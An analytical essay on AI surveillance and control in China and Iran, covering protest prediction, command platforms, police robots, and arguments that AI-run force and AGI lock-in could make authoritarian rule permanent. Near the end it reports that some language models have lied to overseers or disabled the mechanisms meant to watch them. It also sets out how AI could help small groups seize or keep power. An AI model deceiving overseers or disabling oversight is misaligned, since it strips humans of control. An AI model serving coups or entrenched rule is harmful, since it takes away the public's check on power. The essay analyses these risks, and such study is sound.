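An officer can usually check a face match by comparing two pictures, but a prediction that someone will cause unrest often has no right answer to check against. If the police warn a man with a high score and he stays at home, the record doesn't show whether he gave up a plan to protest or never had one. If the police count every quiet outcome as a success, they train the software to treat such warnings as correct.

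This also makes high accuracy very hard to prove. Under a standard statistical rule, a tester who wants to be 95 per cent sure that a system misses no more than one threat in 10,000 has to try it on about 30,000 known threats without a miss. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, finding that many would take a population of about 300 million. The tester would also have to identify them without relying on the police lists used to train the software.

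People also change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how they invent slang, take other routes, switch platforms or leave their phones at home, so last month's pattern is a poor guide to this month's. A petitioner can more easily stop posting angry comments than find a steady job, so software that adapts to evasion may come to rely on people's circumstances, which are weaker evidence of their intentions.

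Officials also add errors. They may hide incidents if their superiors want calm, or exaggerate them if their superiors want vigilance. Suppliers have an interest in overstating their products' reliability. Several of the patented designs would also use incidents that grid workers invent as input, although a program that compares several sources might catch some of them.

Crowd detection like Fujian's avoids much of this. Suppose a county monitors 100 squares and streets and tests each one every 15 minutes, for a total of 9,600 tests a day. If one test in 1,000 gave a false alarm, the county would get about ten false alarms a day. Nearly every alarm would be false, because the average county had fewer than two recorded protests in all of 2025. But an officer could dismiss each false alarm in about a minute by looking at the live picture, so checking them would take about ten minutes a day.

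Rare events are therefore a much smaller problem when a person can check an alarm quickly and reliably. But the warning comes late. By the time a camera can detect an abnormal crowd, the dispute behind it has usually gone unsettled for months. The police also still have to send people to the scene.

### The authoritarian data problem

Repression also affects what the software can learn. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, and that AI developers in autocracies gain from data produced in democracies. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, applies the idea to Chinese social media. It describes a cycle in which the state punishes dissent, so people keep quiet or speak in code, and the software then has fewer examples of open dissent to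 learn from and gets worse at recognising it.

Automated censorship can still work very well once censors know what to look for. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese users talked about it online until censors suppressed the topic. Law cites a user on X who had sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality on WeChat, but the colleague never received it.

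New expressions are harder to catch, because people can invent puns and nicknames faster than censors can list them. Law says platforms therefore use AI for a first scan and leave ambiguous posts to human reviewers. Leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports show a similar division of labour, in which software flags suspicious users or internet traffic and analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

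Foreign models could fill some of the gap, because they learned partly from people who could speak freely. The Guizhou patent proposes using OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool", and a Shenzhen company wants to use Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, to search social media for negative sentiment. China Media Project thinks Chinese models are the more likely choice, since they are improving and carry less risk of leaking data abroad.

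Law doubts that foreign data helps much, because political talk on X differs from the coded language on Chinese platforms. He cites simulations in which adding foreign data did not make up for the bias. His objection is probably weaker for the newest language models. Law assumes that a model must have seen a particular phrase before, but these models may not need to, because they can often work out an unfamiliar pun from its context.

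Predicting who will protest is much harder than understanding a joke. A model trained on the whole internet may recognise every nickname for Xi and still be unable to predict which of two silent villagers will take a train to Beijing to protest. Foreign data doesn't contain that information, and the villagers are too afraid to reveal it.

### The night rides to Kaifeng

The student cycling craze of 2024 shows that officials can misjudge an event even when they have plenty of data. The 65-kilometre rides from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng were easy to notice. Weber describes students setting off after dark on shared bicycles, some with national flags, to eat dumplings in Kaifeng. The authorities stopped the rides only once the bicycles were clogging the highway.

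Software that counts people might have worked better than software that detects anger, which would have found little in a crowd of cheerful students waving the flag. Shared bicycles leave rental records, so officials could have used a simple forecast to predict that the next ride would be much bigger than the last. With a few days' notice, they could have closed a lane or limited the number of bicycles.

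Officials could not have learned from a forecast whether to see the rides as good business for Kaifeng or as a political danger. Weber blames their judgement, since they let the rides grow and then panicked. That may be a little harsh, because tens of thousands of cyclists on a highway at night are a safety problem. Still, the officials' main difficulty was deciding what the crowd meant and what to do about it, and a more accurate count would have solved only part of that.

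### Human review in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a recent example of police using AI for the easier task of finding people they are already looking for. Its police launched SmartView, a network of street cameras, in 2024. They have installed more than 10,000 cameras and plan to have 60,000 by 2028. They switched on facial recognition on 16 November 2026.

The software lets officers search old footage for a suspect's face or request an alert when a particular person next appears on camera, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports. In a trial in October, police found a care-home resident in their eighties within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing.

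People still decide when to use the system and whether to act on its results. An officer of at least inspector rank has to approve each use, and only a small number of trained officers have access. In *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, Zhao (2026) reports that the force said officers would review whatever the system flagged and investigate by other means before acting on it. Mainland police have a similar maxim, which Weber translates as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

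Limiting the searches reduces the number of officers needed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10,000 cameras each record 5,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one face in a million to each person police are looking for. A search for one person would produce 50 false alerts a day, which an officer could check in under an hour. A search for 100 people would produce 5,000, enough to occupy about ten officers full time. With 60,000 cameras, the search for 100 people would occupy about 60 officers.

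The police also lack the computing power to run facial recognition on every camera, so some of their restraint comes from technical limits and may not last. The approval rule is a limited safeguard because the force grants its own permission. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security first among the network's purposes, ahead of preventing and detecting crime, so an inspector could approve a search for a protester as easily as one for a burglar.

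Even with human review, AI can save a lot of staff time. A senior officer said that AI would reduce the huge manpower needed to review footage, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). But the force told Zhao that the time saved would free officers for other police work, so it is not promising a smaller payroll. Even before facial recognition, the police credited SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people by the end of October 2026. More arrests mean more interviews, paperwork and court hearings.

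### Scoring the jobless and the angry

The Chongqing and Guizhou designs do much more than find known faces, and their criteria would mostly flag people who already have problems. If 2 per cent of a city's million residents had been without a steady job for over a year, that criterion alone would mark 20,000 people as high-risk, twice as many as the 99 per cent accurate system wrongly flagged. They might include some of the delivery riders whom local governments recruit as part-time grid workers.

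The Guizhou criteria could also penalise victims of abuse. China Media Project points out that family relationships may be tense because a parent or spouse is abusive, and that the patent does not clearly distinguish a minor criminal record from a serious one. An official who sees only the score and does not know the family might miss this.

Being on the list can worsen the problems that put a person there. Police visits can put off employers and landlords, so a jobless person may stay jobless and keep a high score. The score then looks accurate, even though the visits it prompted helped keep the person out of work.

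The Chongqing system sends its warnings to the police, but the same information could also be useful to an employment office or a doctor. They could use a list of people who have lost their jobs or haven't left home for a week to offer early help, which might settle a grievance before it grew. Some officials do offer such help, like those who helped the former prisoner in Zhejiang. But in Xu's study of earlier surveillance, welfare spending fell behind as security spending rose.

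Like interception, the Chongqing design would give petitioners another complaint. If a farmer raised his voice over land he lost ten years ago, the sensors would alert the police, even though his anger may be justified, and the land dispute would remain unresolved. Petitioners who learn how the room works can stay calm there, or avoid it and take their complaint straight to Beijing.

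## Command platforms that bypass local officials

Warnings from the Chongqing design go to the local police, who may be protecting the officials a petitioner has come to complain about. The police would find it harder to hide these warnings if they also appeared on a screen in Beijing. Chinese cities and provinces are building command platforms that combine data from many agencies and show senior officials events as they happen. The platforms are meant to let the centre see trouble, and perhaps act on it, without relying on local reports. If that worked, AI would solve much of the agent problem even without saving money.

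### From city brains to shared screens

A city brain is software that combines data from a city's cameras, sensors and public services to help officials manage traffic, emergencies and policing. In *Tyranny of City Brain*, Liyanage treats it as the system that governs the whole "smart city". Hangzhou could track cars a decade ago. According to Weber, it now also tracks pedestrians, cyclists and the goods that pass through its airports and railway stations.

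Connecting the systems has been the hard part, because cities and provinces bought technology from different firms, and even within one city the police often use software that doesn't work with that of other services. The effort to connect them fits a wider policy called "Safe China", which joins policing and surveillance to the everyday management of society. *Integrating Stability Maintenance into Comprehensive Governance* (Trevaskes and Lin, 2024) describes Safe China as the form stability maintenance has taken under Xi Jinping and identifies integration as the policy's main principle.

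*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), a newsletter by journalists who used to work in China, describes a police handbook that Tsinghua University published in 2018. The planners wanted police anywhere to be able to search the same data, so the handbook sets out common formats. Each person gets a single code, called a hash, which the system calculates from several identifiers. Screenshots from the police in Hunan province show hotel check-ins in real time, train and plane journeys, call and bank records, and warnings when a "high-risk" person arrives in an officer's area.

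Two groups of provinces have begun to share data. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei form one group, with about 109 million people, and Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang form the other, with 174 million. Together they have a fifth of China's population. Weber writes that the Party can monitor all of them on two screens. That probably overstates what data sharing has achieved so far, because systems within a single city are often incompatible.

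Language models make the combined data easier to use. Police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras by description, and the software can suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identifies iFlyTek as a major supplier of language models to police, courts and prisons.

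Lenovo's Urban Super Intelligent System, introduced in March 2025, goes further because it can carry out decisions. A "superagent" coordinates AI agents for transport, commerce and other services, and these agents exchange data on traffic, sales and passenger numbers.

### Running systems and promised ones

Much of the case for these platforms rests on what they are supposed to do later.

| Platform | In use | Announced or expected |
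|---|---|---|
| City brains | Tracking of people and vehicles in Hangzhou, and chatbots for residents | A new version in Hangzhou, and a city brain for Hong Kong |
| Data shared between provinces | Beijing with Hebei, and a second group around Shanghai | Live data from Tibet, and a national command centre |
| Language models for police | Camera searches and advice on patrols | Models that command police units |
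| Lenovo's system | Launched in Yichang and Wuyishan, where people approve crucial decisions | Public security agents that act without approval |

Hong Kong announced its plan only in September 2026, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). Weber says language models are already taking over command work, but in his examples they advise officers. His account of Lenovo's system relies on Chinese press and online reports from its launch. These are good evidence that the system exists but weak evidence of how well it works.

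Cities also own their city brains, and local governments bought most of the cameras, so a city's own leaders and police chief are the first to get a better view. Beijing gains only if the data reach the central government. According to Weber, information from Tibet still has to pass through layers of officials, even though Tibet is one of the places where Beijing most fears unrest.

The ambition to use AI to predict threats to social order predates the language models. Schwarck (2017) reports in *Behind the Golden Shield* that Meng Jianzhu, who was about to retire as security chief, briefed China's top leaders on the idea in September 2017.

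### Why security agencies serve themselves

Political scientists describe the agent problem as a form of moral hazard, which arises when someone acts for another person who cannot fully observe or control the agent's actions. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model a ruler who depends on a security agency to stop opponents from organising. The agency can serve itself through what they call "politics", using its influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", enriching itself without reducing the ruler's gains, for example by extorting firms.

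In the model, both the ruler and the agency are better off when the agency can engage only in politics than when it can choose between politics and corruption, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power. This holds even though one might expect a ruler to fear politics more than corruption.

An example with invented numbers shows how corruption can do this damage. Suppose a security chief's post is worth 20 million yuan to him, and he loses it if the ruler falls. Careful work against plots would cut the ruler's chance of falling from 10 to 5 per cent, so that work is worth 0.05 × 20 million, or 1 million yuan, to the chief. If he could make 1.2 million by extorting firms in the same hours, he would choose extortion, and the ruler's risk would stay at 10 per cent. A chief who had used his influence to get a better deal from the ruler would have more to lose and more reason to protect the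 ruler.

A data platform could change the chief's choice if it let the ruler find and confiscate a quarter of the extorted money. Extortion would then bring in only 900,000 yuan, and the chief would go back to watching for plots. But the platform would need to reveal police conduct, and street cameras mostly record citizens.

Local officials may also know things that the centre cannot see. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) calls some protests "ungovernable" because the tactics available to local officials cannot control them. Officials who can identify these protests can work more effectively, but they can also use that knowledge to defy orders. Some have reasons to, such as political disagreement with the regime or a need to respond to local people.

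Only the army can defeat mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, which creates another difficulty for a ruler who faces it. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that the army uses this position to demand more autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the leadership breaks the resulting bargain. His model predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is intermediate, and his data on many countries support this. A plausible reason is that a ruler with little to fear from the public doesn't need the army's help, while one in great danger accepts its demands without resisting.

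Surveillance reduces the ruler's need for soldiers if it keeps opposition small, but Svolik's result suggests that the risk of military intervention could rise if surveillance only turns a severe threat into a moderate one.

### What a live feed can remove

A live feed helps much more with some of these problems than with others. The assessments below are inferences from the theory and from what the platforms record.

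| Problem | Effect of a live feed |
|---|---|
| Officials hide a protest | Hiding it gets harder if cameras or phones record it |
| Officers skip patrols or arrive late | Superiors can check positions and times |
| Police extort firms or take bribes | Little changes unless the feed covers payments and police conduct |
| Local officials know which protests they can control | Video helps a little, but doesn't show how people will react to force |
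| The army has leverage in a crisis | The ruler still needs people to confront the crowd |

Hiding protests is where the feed should help most. Let V be the penalty an official suffers when his superiors learn of a protest, P the extra penalty for having hidden it, and d the chance that they find out anyway. Reporting the protest costs him V. Hiding it costs him d × (V + P) on average, so hiding pays when:

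(1 − d) × V > d × P

In Song County, only one in 25 petitions to Beijing reached the register used for rankings. If the chance of detecting concealment, d, is 0.04, the extra penalty has to be more than 24 times V, the official's gain from concealment, to make officials report honestly. If a live feed raises d to 0.8, the penalty only has to be more than a quarter of V, so Beijing could get honest reports with fairly mild punishments.

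But the feed also gives officials a stronger reason to keep incidents from becoming visible. If hiding carries no extra penalty, an official's expected penalty for a protest rises twentyfold, from 0.04 V to 0.8 V. He could settle the dispute, as Beijing would presumably like, or stop the petitioner at home before a camera at the railway station records anything. As long as the one-vote veto punishes visible trouble more than unsettled disputes, he will choose whichever is cheaper.

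Beijing probably has time to review the protests themselves. If the two groups of provinces account for a fifth of China's protests, they had about three a day in 2025, based on Freedom House's count of 5,343 events nationwide. Even at the official 2008 level of 127,000 mass incidents, they would have about 70 a day. Ordinary disputes are far more common. One district of Hangzhou received more than a million complaints and reports about online shopping in 2025, and no central office could judge cases on that scale across the country without software or local staff. A live feed therefore gives Beijing a much better view of protests than of the disputes that cause them.

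### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) examine how Chinese security officials understand intelligentization (the integration of AI into internal security work), what problems it is meant to solve, and what it may lead to. They conclude that it is "a workaround, not a restructuring".

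According to Rinaldi and Mei, decades of economic and social change have made internal security harder to manage. Xi has centralised political authority over it but hasn't unified the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms are meant to give the centre a better view despite these divisions. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones.

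A restructuring would involve changing who appoints and promotes officials. A local Party committee normally chooses the head of a local state agency, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical*. A police chief may therefore owe his job to the same local leaders who want a protest kept quiet. A few agencies have "vertical leadership", in which a higher office of the same agency controls appointments. State security has been moving toward vertical leadership, and one speaker urged its officers to help put the whole system under the ministry's own Party committee.

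A data platform changes what an officer's superiors can see, but unlike vertical leadership, it doesn't change whom he has to please. Local leaders keep their power over appointments, which makes the platform easier to introduce but also limits what it can achieve, because the people who respond to an alert still depend on those leaders for promotion.

Neither reform would align Beijing's interests with the public's. A police chief who answers only to Beijing might report land disputes more honestly, but Beijing could still tell him to silence the farmers involved.

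### People still supply the data

Weber expects local officials to lose the ability to play down riots or exaggerate successes, because cameras have no promotion to win or punishment to avoid. This argument is strong where a camera sends its pictures straight to a higher office, but local people decide where to put the camera, when to repair it and which events to mark as resolved.

Many platforms also depend on written reports. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) finds that some proposed prediction systems would use reports from social services, which can leave out a dispute as easily as a grid worker can.

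Local police have made mistakes as well as hidden things. NetAskari says many regional officers lacked the training to enter data properly. With a standard hash function, one wrong digit in an identifier produces a completely different code, so a typing mistake could make one person appear as two. Automatic collection has since reduced this problem, because much of the data now comes directly from phones and online services. NetAskari's journalists found that police in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas sometimes located them surprisingly quickly, which suggests that the system can work well despite its errors.

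Language models may also filter the information that reaches command centres. Under a 2025 national standard for generative AI services, developers are to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models with 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls at several layers of the systems. If a command centre used such a model to summarise video of a protest, the summary might leave out the slogan on a banner. Suppliers can presumably remove some controls for the police but not fill the gaps that censorship leaves in the training data.

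Official statistics don't settle whether the centre now gets better information. Criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, and Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety. But the police forces that record these cases want to look successful, so the fall could partly reflect how they count. Freedom House's count of protests and other dissent rose by 44 per cent in the same year, which shows that falling crime is a poor measure of political stability.

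### Why a ruler may want rival agencies

Some of the fragmentation may be deliberate. According to China Leadership Monitor, the Ministry of Public Security does most domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security plays a smaller role, targeting people with suspected foreign connections and members of ethnic minorities. Pei argues that the Party keeps several agencies to avoid depending on one organisation or stream of information. Rivalry between them also makes it harder for any one agency to turn against the leadership.

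A single platform could weaken this protection. Suppose two agencies each fail to report one serious incident in five. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same incident only one time in 25. If both rely on the same platform and it misses one incident in five, the ruler also misses one in five. Whoever runs the platform could also hide an incident from both agencies at once.

Weber sees the data feed as one more source of information. In his account, Beijing keeps its rival agencies and uses the cameras to check their reports. He compares the system to an octopus, whose arms can act on their own while a central brain keeps overall control. His account answers the objection as long as the sources stay independent. But the more completely the platforms combine police, transport and city data, the harder it becomes to check one source against another.

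Keeping the streams separate also means that the state pays for duplicate staff and equipment, and it gives each agency a reason to withhold data that give it an advantage over its rivals. Some of the inefficiency that the platforms are supposed to remove is therefore useful to the ruler.

### Suppliers and engineers as new agents

A command platform moves power from officials who write reports to people who control databases. In Zhengzhou, a manager at the city's big-data company helped change the health codes of bank depositors. An engineer with similar access to a command platform could delete an alert or lower a person's risk score, and senior officials might never know.

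Ordinary officers also gain power. NetAskari found that a single officer with a login and the right permissions could apparently see travel, calls and bank records at any hour, without a court order. An officer could use that access to help a friend or blackmail a business owner. Such corruption would be the kind of moral hazard that weakens the ruler in Dragu and Przeworski's model.

Beijing has some advantages over these new agents. It can vet a few hundred engineers more easily than the 1,800 people who worked on stability in Yun'an alone, and a well-designed system records every search. Suppliers also have no troops, so they cannot bargain with a ruler as an army can. But they have a commercial interest in hiding faults, and a city whose systems only work with one firm's software may struggle to replace that firm.

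Weber reports that Chinese police now see themselves as technology managers, risk predictors and social mediators. They maintain that a complex crisis needs a person with emotional intelligence, but Weber wonders whether they already rely too much on the technology. If an officer had to approve 1,000 of the Lenovo system's decisions in an eight-hour shift, each would get about 29 seconds, and the officer could start approving them out of habit without checking them.

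The software may also fail to follow orders. Weber notes that some language models have lied or disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them, and worries that a whole city's system could do the same. He calls the choice between human officials and AI a dilemma for the Party, because officials make mistakes that could threaten the regime, while an AI system may make different ones that nobody fully understands.

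### When Beijing can no longer claim ignorance

Being distant from local abuses helps the central government politically. Weber writes that the security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints direct anger away from the top leadership. If a national command centre appears to give Beijing a direct view of every town, people may ask why Beijing still ignores their complaints.

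A national command platform could make it harder for Beijing to blame local officials for abuses. In the Zhengzhou health code scandal, the city's own disciplinary authorities punished the officials involved, and state media could criticise the red codes as a local abuse. If a national platform had flagged 1,317 unusual code changes on the first day, people could have asked why Beijing did nothing until the depositors complained.

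The danger depends on what people believe the central government can see. NetAskari finds that many Chinese people are not fully aware of how much the authorities can do, even though some of the technical literature is public. That limited awareness would protect Beijing to some extent. But state media also praise AI for making the country safer, which makes it harder for the government to claim that it didn't know about a problem.

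Beijing could still blame local officials for failing to act. A platform that records when an alert arrived and who opened it gives investigators better evidence than paper files, which can go missing. Blaming local officials would probably work for an isolated scandal, but blaming one county after another would become less convincing if the same kind of land dispute kept appearing on the platform for years.

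Central officials might then prefer not to receive some alerts. An alert that a ministry received and ignored could be used against it, just as a recorded petition can be used against a county. To protect itself, the ministry could accept only the most serious alerts and have the provinces handle the rest, which would leave the leadership relying on provincial reports again.

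## Force without human officers and the permanence of authoritarian rule

Even if a command platform showed Beijing every protest, the leadership would still need police or soldiers to end the ones that grew, and those people can refuse. Some researchers argue that AI could remove this risk, and that a regime with a growing economy and machines that carry out its orders might last indefinitely. Events in Iran show how much a government still depends on people willing to shoot.

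### Iran's dress code and its cameras

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Jina Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. The government crushed them and then turned to technology to enforce the rule. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government installed AI street cameras to detect uncovered women. According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), in April 2024 it also used drones and reportedly installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university.

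Much of the enforcement in Iran still depended on people to spot uncovered women and impound cars. An app called Nazer let police and approved citizens report an uncovered woman in a car by entering the number plate, place and time. The system then alerted the police and texted the car's owner, and the police could impound the car if the owner ignored the message. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of "Surveillance and Interception" on Citizens* (2025) found that Iran still lacked the technical capacity for full facial recognition. The state instead combined CCTV with phone data, identity records and some AI tools.

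Enforcement of Iran's dress code eased after a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. By December the morality police had disappeared from the streets and the warning texts had stopped, according to DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025). RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* describes women walking through Tehran in sleeveless tops although the rules remain in force. CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) reports that women were still defying the dress code in August 2026, while a television show made for the Tehran city government called for action against them.

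Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Iran as a country where AI cameras could not prevent an uprising. Iran is a weak test of that claim because the cameras were used to detect uncovered hair, and part of the system had stopped working months earlier. The case is better evidence of what a regime needs once people are in the streets.

### January 2026 and the disputed death toll

The protests in Iran began on 28 December 2025 over the country's economic collapse and soon reached all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government cut internet and telephone service. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered a crackdown "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns, according to the *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) by the UN Fact-Finding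 Mission on Iran. The commander of the police special forces said police had used no firearms against protesters.

Estimates of the number of dead differ by a factor of about ten.

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Official count, including security forces |
| Iran Human Rights, 22 January | At least 3,428 | Killings it had documented so far |
| OSW, 19 January | About 13,000 protesters and 500 security personnel | "Moderate estimates" |
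| HRANA, February | 7,007, with 11,744 more cases under review | Individually verified deaths |
| Forbidden Stories | More than 30,000 | Early estimates for 8 and 9 January |

Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) calls the official figure not credible and says its own count is well below the real number. The figure in *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, is probably not an independent estimate, because it is close to the sum of the 3,919 deaths that the US-based agency HRANA had confirmed by 18 January and the 8,949 it was still checking. That sum had risen to almost 19,000 in HRANA's later report, *The Crimson Winter*, which covers the first 50 days.

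The figure from Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, is in line with Anastasopoulos and Lian, who write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Estimates this high rely largely on hospital records and unnamed officials, sources that outsiders cannot easily check. The UN mission could not give a precise number but called the scale "staggering". HRANA's verified cases are good evidence for a minimum of about 7,000 deaths, and the true number is probably higher. That minimum is more than twelve times the roughly 550 deaths OSW gives for the 2022 protests.

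The size of the crowds is also uncertain. The UN mission refers to millions of people, while Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) refers to tens of thousands. HRANA counted protests in 203 cities and 53,777 arrests. The number of protesters must have been well above tens of thousands, unless police arrested a large share of them or many people who had not protested.

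### Who did the shooting

Iran's government deployed police special forces, the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia, and plainclothes agents. It also brought in foreign fighters. Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) puts their number at more than 800, from Lebanon's Hezbollah and several Iraqi militias, while OSW mentions reports of up to 5,000 from Iraq. Foreign fighters are useful against protesters because they are unlikely to have relatives or neighbours in the crowd.

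Few members of the security forces are known to have refused. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from a British defence think tank, found few credible signs of high-level defections in January. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post cites monitors who reported on 8 January that the authorities had allegedly arrested several members of the security forces for refusing to fire on protesters. It was the only such incident the monitors had seen by then. The Media Line describes a Revolutionary Guard who stopped coming to work that day, citing severe depression. The internet shutdown probably hid other cases, but there was no mutiny large enough to stop the killing.

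In February 1979 the Iranian army decided the outcome of the revolution by refusing to defend the government the shah had left behind. It declared itself neutral, and the government fell within hours. According to OSW, the Iranian authorities kept the elite together and their forces loyal in 2026 by presenting the protests as a foreign attack.

Surveillance became more important once the shooting had cleared the streets. The authorities used phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted messages to compile lists of suspected protesters (CircleID, *Iran expands digital dragnet after crushing protests*). An Iranian researcher told Forbidden Stories that the evidence pointed to the Russian face-matching program FindFace, although nobody could prove it. Even this phase needed people. Agents went to homes and shops to demand CCTV footage (Iran International, *Security forces pressure shop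 owners to hand over CCTV footage*, 2026), and plainclothes forces made the arrests (Hafezi, *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest*, 2026).

By November, courts had sentenced to death at least 121 people arrested over the protests, according to a rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026). Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets. That fear comes mostly from what happens to people after their arrest. Street surveillance alone had not produced it, since women kept ignoring the dress code in view of the cameras.

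### What police robots do in China

Replacing the people who did this work would require machines that can confront a crowd. Chinese police have bought many robots, but most of them patrol, give information or direct traffic.

| Place | Machines | Tasks | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi | Traffic robots, service robots and more than 20 specialised robot dogs | Warning riders without helmets, answering questions, bomb disposal, guiding crowds, carrying supplies | City police, through their command centre |
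| Hangzhou | The humanoid Bin Xiaoxin, other robots, drones and driverless cars | Patrols, face recognition, 3D records of crime scenes | Police in the Binjiang district |
| Shenzhen | Traffic robot in Futian district | Traffic duty | Traffic police |
| Zhuhai, Ningxia and Guangxi | Nexwise robot dog | Street patrols, with a net to fire at an attacker | Local users, but the dog can react on its own |

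In Wuxi, officers with augmented reality glasses can view a robot's video feed and direct it from a distance. Ji Jing reports that the city also plans to let robots patrol residential areas independently and report incidents to the command centre. These robots belong to the local police, so they don't solve Beijing's agent problem. If the police chief in Wuxi wanted to hide a protest, he could use the robots to do it as easily as he could use his officers.

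The Nexwise dog comes closest to using force without an officer's decision. Tay writes that the dog can respond on its own to more than 200 situations and fires its net when someone in front of it raises a knife. This departs from the police maxim that machines should assist and people should decide. But a raised knife is easy to recognise, and an officer still has to come and make the arrest, which robots are not allowed to do.

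A crowd is much harder to handle. If 100 robot dogs each caught one person, they would stop one per cent of a crowd of 10,000. Someone would then have to untangle, search, transport and guard the 100 people in the nets. In Iran, police and other forces arrested more than 1,000 people a day for 50 days. No Chinese city has shown machines that can do this. Even the new police aircraft that Tay saw, which can carry a net launcher, needs a pilot.

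### Why killing is easier to automate than arrest

A regime willing to kill could use armed drones without waiting for robots that can make arrests, because a drone doesn't have to restrain people or take them to a police station. Armies already use such drones, usually with a human operator. Firing into crowds, as Iran's forces did, requires much less judgement than identifying and detaining particular people.

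Operators can also refuse, but a ruler needs fewer of them. Suppose a security force has 100,000 members and only 2 per cent would fire on a crowd. Those 2,000 people, spread over the 203 Iranian cities that had protests, would average about ten per city, too few to clear the streets on foot. If each of them controlled five armed drones, every city would have about 50 drones. A ruler could therefore become much less dependent on his troops long before machines act without any human control.

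Machines would also spare a regime casualties among its own forces. HRANA counted 207 dead and 4,884 injured among Iran's military and security forces. Officers who fear for their lives may desert, and drone operators in a distant building have less reason to. They may also find it easier to shoot people from a distance.

A regime could use drones to massacre protesters and clear a square, but it would still need people to keep factories, hospitals and ports working. If those workers went on strike by staying home, there would be no crowd for the drones to shoot at. The regime could force some of them back with threats, but it would stop depending on them entirely only if machines could also do their jobs.

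### The argument for permanent rule

The case for permanent AI-supported rule has four steps.

1. Rulers need many people to obey them, and regimes have fallen when soldiers and officials refused.
2. AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and a ruler could build it so that it does not refuse.
3. Economic growth from AI could pay for the machines.
4. AI does not age, and its goals can be copied exactly, so the system could outlive its founder.

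Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) develop the first two steps in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many others to cooperate, which has protected societies from takeover by small groups. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken that protection. They focus mainly on how someone could take power, but an existing ruler could use the same systems to keep it.

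The fourth step comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental work people can do. An institution run by such AI could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places, and use the other copies to detect and correct a change in any one. Human institutions cannot preserve their goals this way because each generation of officials interprets the founders' aims differently. The paper concludes that such an AI-run institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

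### How refusal spreads

Iran in 1979 and Eastern Europe in 1989 support the first step. The Diplomat's *China's Paper Tiger Surveillance State* uses the economist Timur Kuran's work to explain why the fall of the communist governments surprised nearly everyone. Many people disliked their government but hid their opinion until they saw enough others speak out.

The same logic applies to soldiers. Suppose one soldier in a unit of ten will refuse to fire in any case, another will refuse once he has seen one refusal, a third once he has seen two, and so on. All ten end up refusing. If the second soldier waits for two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses. This small difference determines whether the unit mutinies or shoots, and no commander could reliably predict which, since soldiers hide their willingness to refuse.

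The Diplomat argues that heavy surveillance makes people's real views harder to know, because people who feel constantly watched hide them even in private. It suggests that rulers would learn most from surveillance that is frequent but not constant. This is a plausible reason to expect surprise uprisings in China, but an uprising would topple the government only if the security forces also wavered. Iran's leaders survived a nationwide uprising. Using machines in place of human officers could make uprisings even less dangerous to rulers, because machines would not watch one another for signs of refusal.

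Coups, however, have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. Coup plotters also need troops who will obey them instead of the ruler, so the effect of AI depends on whose orders the machines follow.

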